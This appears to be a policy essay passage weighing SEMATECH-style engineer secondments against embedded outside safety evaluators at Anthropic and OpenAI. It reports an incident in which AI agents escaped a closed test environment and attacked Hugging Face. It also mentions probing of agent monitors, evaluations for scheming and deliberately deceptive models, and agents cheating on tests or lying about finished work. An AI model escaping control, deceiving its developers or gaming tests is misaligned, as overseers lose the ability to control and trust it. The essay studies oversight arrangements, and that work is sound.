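In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, this was the first verifiable case of a major developer losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

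Two months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he proposed that leading developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access," with offices, badges and company laptops. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds that Anthropic committed to this on its own and that Sam Altman said OpenAI, which he runs, would do it too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that at the end of September executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

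Anthropic moved first, saying in October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Two other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, is still working out its arrangement.

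*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes at length the terms of agreements OpenAI signed with four organizations on November 16. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce will spend about six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train.

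Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, pointed out that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These details come from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

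Even so, four months is long by earlier standards. METR lists two visits, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. They found new weaknesses both times. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (Mother Jones' parent organization has sued OpenAI.) The team had so much material to read that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

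Rival AI developers came closest to helping each other directly in the summer of 2025. According to OpenAI, it and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published the results. Neither company had to host the other's staff to do this.

Government institutes have tested models too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to ChatGPT Agent and found two security flaws. An attacker who combined these flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control about half the time. CAISI's own team did this work. A secondment, in which a developer lends an employee to the institute and later takes her back, would be closer to SEMATECH's program.

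Secondment might also help with pay. Leading researchers at AI companies could earn nearly $1 million a year, far more than government agencies offered (Haven 2024, *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*). A seconded researcher could keep her salary, as SEMATECH's assignees did. But someone on a developer's payroll would then be helping the institute test that developer or its competitors.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who has access to what | Term | Who receives the findings |
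|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Probably METR | Six evaluators see roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Meant to be ongoing | The public, after narrow redactions |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR | Not stated | Narrower publication rights than METR's |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not stated | One chapter of a risk report | One review at a time | Anthropic, and the public if it approves |
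| Apollo at OpenAI | Not stated | Six evaluators see selected models, training data and monitoring records | 4 months | The public, after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Models and records from one training run | Not stated | The public, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not stated | Selected models, tests and results | About 6 weeks | OpenAI; the public, but not for internal-only models |
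| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | The internals of models in training | Not stated | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's joint tests | Apparently each company | The other's released models | Summer 2025 | Both companies and the public |
| CAISI's tests of OpenAI's agent | Apparently the government | Early access to the product | July 2025 | OpenAI, with a public summary |

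None of these is a joint laboratory with borrowed staff. In his essay, Amodei did ask developers in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, but that is different from lending engineers.

### Learning for an employer and checking a host

Everyone understood that assignees in Austin were there to benefit their employers, but an embedded evaluator may have to tell the public things her host would rather keep quiet. Some of what made assignees useful would therefore make an evaluator hard to trust.

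William Spencer thought a company should greet a returning assignee with a promotion or a bonus. If Anthropic gave a METR evaluator a bonus, or hinted at a job, readers would have good reason to doubt her next report. During a long stay, an evaluator learns which engineer to ask about a failed test, but she also makes friends whom a harsh report would hurt. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. METR is there by invitation, without the legal authority that bank inspectors have.

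Who pays also matters more for an evaluator. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has a good deal of other business with Anthropic, including a partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude models (Anthropic, 2025).

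METR's critics question its independence too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that Open Philanthropy, one of METR's funders, has a co-founder who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The article also says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. Tom's Guide instead reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least that much in AI safety over the period, so the figure is probably not a fee.

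An evaluator can also learn things she is not free to pass on. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. This is a reasonable precaution against publishing gossip, but SEMATECH's engineers seem to have learned a lot from one another in conversation, and a rival that reads Apollo's report will get little of that kind of knowledge.

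METR could carry knowledge between companies more directly, because it works with several of them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review non-public evidence, and METR wrote each company a private report. These private reports resemble SEMATECH's blind benchmarking, in which a company saw where it stood but not who had done better. METR may know that two companies had the same weakness and that one has fixed it, but if it learned the details in confidence, it presumably cannot explain the fix to the other, which is largely what an assignee program exists to allow.

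### The secrets inside safety work

SEMATECH's members talked fairly freely about equipment but kept their process recipes to themselves. Some AI safety work would be as easy to share as the equipment data. OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's released models without revealing their training methods, and an account of how an agent escaped a closed environment probably gives a rival little help in building a stronger agent.

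The training that makes a model behave well is a harder case. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning with human feedback, which trains a model partly on the judgments of hired workers. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a project at Anthropic to build a deliberately deceptive model and see whether this training would remove the deception. An engineer could report the outcome of such a project and give away little, but if she explained exactly how her company gets good results from the training, she would reveal how it makes its product.

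This problem has already come up in evaluators' negotiations. Reuters reports that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which has led to disputes and redactions. According to Mother Jones, METR has said that independent researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including training code. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic have more access than any others, but they cannot see how the models are designed.

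Rivals could more easily share work on testing AI systems, because nobody is very good at it yet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results meaningful outside the settings where researchers obtained them. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said the problem gets worse as systems become more complex. SEMATECH made good progress on common methods for evaluating new machines, and a shared method for testing AI agents would be a similar project. A company might still hesitate to show competitors how weak its tests are.

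### What antitrust law allows

Holland & Knight distinguishes sharply between doing safety research together and agreeing to slow down. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as a bare agreement to restrict output, as illegal without asking about their effects. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could be one of these, and good intentions probably wouldn't make it legal. For a genuine collaboration, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Companies are therefore much safer if they, in the firm's words, "jointly invest in safety research" while each sets its own development timeline.

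This distinction favors a laboratory like SEMATECH's over much of what Amodei wanted. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes his request for a waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He was surely right about embedded evaluators, because a company can invite them in without making any agreement with its competitors.

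A joint laboratory would need more legal care. The 1984 law that protected SEMATECH survives in amended form as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, but Holland & Knight think it offers only partial protection here. According to *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, the government also withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

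The newsletter also identifies a risk that SEMATECH largely avoided. A company that helps decide how safe a certain kind of model must be can influence when a competitor releases its model. SEMATECH's tests of an etching machine could embarrass the machine's supplier but did not determine whether Intel could sell its next chip. If a joint AI laboratory developed a test that members had to pass before each release, engineers on loan from one company would be helping to write a rule for another. The laboratory would reduce this risk if it developed methods and left each company, or a regulator, to decide how to use the results.

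### Poaching

Spencer said that competitors tried to hire SEMATECH's assignees after they returned. The temptation would be greater in AI, where pay is much higher and people already move between rivals. All seven founders of Anthropic had worked at OpenAI, according to Vox. A company that lent its best safety engineer to a joint laboratory would be introducing her to rivals who might want to hire her. The companies could promise not to recruit each other's assignees, but that agreement could create antitrust trouble.

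On the other hand, this movement already spreads know-how without an assignee program, so the program would add less. Competition for staff may spread safety practices too. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei is also describing his own company's influence, and the other companies may take an interest in a practice without adopting it.

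A developer could also buy one of its outside evaluators. OpenAI reportedly considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The deal would have made one of the four outside organizations part of the company it was helping to assess.

### Who would act on what she learned?

At Motorola, an engineer with a better cleaning schedule needed a manager to release a machine for a trial. An engineer returning to an AI developer with a better way to monitor agents would need computing time, permission to change the company's internal tools, and perhaps someone willing to delay a training run. It is unclear whether safety teams can always get these things.

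Anthropic at least had a team that could understand outside findings. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, the company gave METR a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team (METR, 2025). Anthropic now encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. But a team that can criticize a report may still lack the power to delay a release.

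At OpenAI, safety staff's communication with outside evaluators became the subject of a dispute. In the autumn of 2026 the company fired three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

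Whichever account is right, the firings could make an assignment less attractive. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Someone with that fear may hesitate to spend six months working alongside competitors, where useful conversations often come close to confidential information.

To influence safety decisions, a returning engineer would also need a way to reach whoever makes them, and a place on a research team may not give her one. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) lists several such decisions that OpenAI's staff made around the July attack, including how to supervise an unreleased model and how soon to resume training after a partial fix. It argues that the nonprofit with authority over OpenAI must answer for them.

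### A common threat, and a reason to adopt

The Hugging Face attack frightened the AI industry somewhat as Japan's success had frightened American chipmakers. Amodei cited the attack, and within hours the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported some version of his plan. But each chipmaker was losing sales to companies abroad, and better manufacturing would help it win them back. AI developers face a danger that comes partly from their own products, and a developer that slows down in response may lose business to one that doesn't.

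In AI, the foreign rival, China, adds to the pressure to go faster. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins." Chinese state media, meanwhile, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals can sometimes restrain themselves but commercial ones rarely do. Fear of Japan brought companies to Austin but did not persuade AT&T to share its process data, so even a threat that united AI developers might not make their engineers candid.

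I think the weaker commercial reward is the larger problem. When a new wafer clamp halved defects at Texas Instruments, the company could sell more of the chips it made. A system that stops an AI agent from doing something dangerous may slow the agent down or use expensive computing power, and the harm it prevents may have fallen on somebody else, so a manager who didn't install it would show better quarterly figures.

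That isn't true of all safety work. Customers don't want an agent that breaks into other companies' computers or lies about having finished a job, so tools that catch such behavior can improve the product. Failures have also become more expensive. California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. SEMATECH did better once it worked on machines that its members wanted to buy anyway. Developers that set up a joint laboratory could likewise begin with monitoring and security, where a company that adopts the results gets some of the benefit itself.

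### Two years and six doublings

A common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a system can complete with 50 percent success, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), said this length was doubling roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar rate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using a stricter standard of 80 percent success. At that rate, the length would double six times during a two-year assignment, so systems that could manage a one-hour task when an engineer left her home company would manage a 64-hour task when she returned.

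The rate may not hold. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole, and the table also shows what would happen at that slower pace.

| Time away | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
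| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times |

For comparison, memory chips quadrupled in capacity about every three years in SEMATECH's time, so capacity grew by a factor of roughly two and a half over a two-year assignment. Storage and task length measure different things, but an AI engineer's knowledge would probably go out of date much sooner than a chip engineer's did. Her knowledge of a particular model's weaknesses might be useless after two years. General skills, such as designing tests that an agent can't easily cheat on, should last longer, though a much more capable agent may find ways to cheat that she never considered.

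A shorter tour would help, particularly with results from its early months. Suppose she learns a method in her third month away and her company needs three months after her return to adopt it. The method would be 24 months old at adoption after a two-year tour, but only six months old after a six-month tour. At the faster rate, task length would have grown by a factor of 2.8 in those six months, instead of 64 in 24 months.

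Shorter stays mean that more people have to settle in. If each person needs a month, one place in the laboratory yields 23 useful months over two years with a single occupant, 20 with four people staying six months each, and 16 with eight staying three months each. Six months therefore looks better than three, unless newcomers become useful in much less than a month. Evaluators face a similar trade-off. Apollo Research argued in November 2026 that they need "persistent, deep access" to check a company's claims about scheming, its word for a model secretly pursuing its own ends. Its own first stay at OpenAI was to last four months.

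Engineers could also send results to their companies before their tours end. Much AI safety work is software, which a company can copy in minutes, as SEMATECH's members did with its cost-of-ownership model. An engineer might write a monitoring tool in the laboratory on Monday and have colleagues at her company trying it by Friday, though she would still need to explain which of its warnings to take seriously.

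The time needed to set up a laboratory could be a bigger obstacle than the length of a tour. SEMATECH took about two years to get organized. An AI laboratory that took as long would go through six doublings before its program was properly under way, which is a strong reason to build on an existing organization.

### The case for and against each design

SEMATECH's design suits AI developers that want to learn. Each company chooses people it wants back, pays them and has a reason to listen when they return. At a neutral site, engineers can also discover that their companies share some of the same secrets. The obstacles are slow setup, poaching and the difficulty of separating safety work from model training. Small developers might also be left out. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly safety rules favor established companies, and SEMATECH's minimum dues similarly put small chipmakers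 at a disadvantage. SEMATECH also had federal funding, while the White House has so far offered AI developers only a voluntary pledge.

A laboratory of this kind could not vouch for its members' safety, because every engineer there would have an employer to protect and competitors to worry about. It could develop tests and monitoring methods for outside bodies to use on the companies.

Embedded evaluators are much easier to introduce. One company can start alone, as Anthropic did, without a new institution or an agreement with rivals. The evaluators can find problems that the staff have missed or stopped noticing, and tell the public about them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as wanting them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. None of OpenAI's first four assessments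 covers that, according to thezvi. The host can also still decide whom to invite and what to show them. This design spreads good practice indirectly, because the evaluators have no AI company of their own to bring methods back to. People at other developers have to read their reports and be willing and able to use them.

Safety staff placed inside a rival would be hard to fool, which is the strongest argument for placing them there. An engineer who has spent three years watching Anthropic's models cheat on tests knows where to look for cheating at OpenAI, and her employer would want her to find it. The same expertise and incentive are also the main argument against placing her there, because OpenAI could never be sure whether she was looking for dangers or for ideas, and outsiders could not be sure that she described the faults fairly. Samsung's engineers at Selete did work in a competitor's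 clean room, but on machines that any chipmaker could buy. In the 2025 exercise, each company got some of the same benefit by testing the other's released models from its own offices. That arrangement couldn't cover unreleased models or internal systems like those involved in the Hugging Face attack. A rival's expertise would be most useful there, but those are also the places where a company would find a rival's presence hardest to accept.
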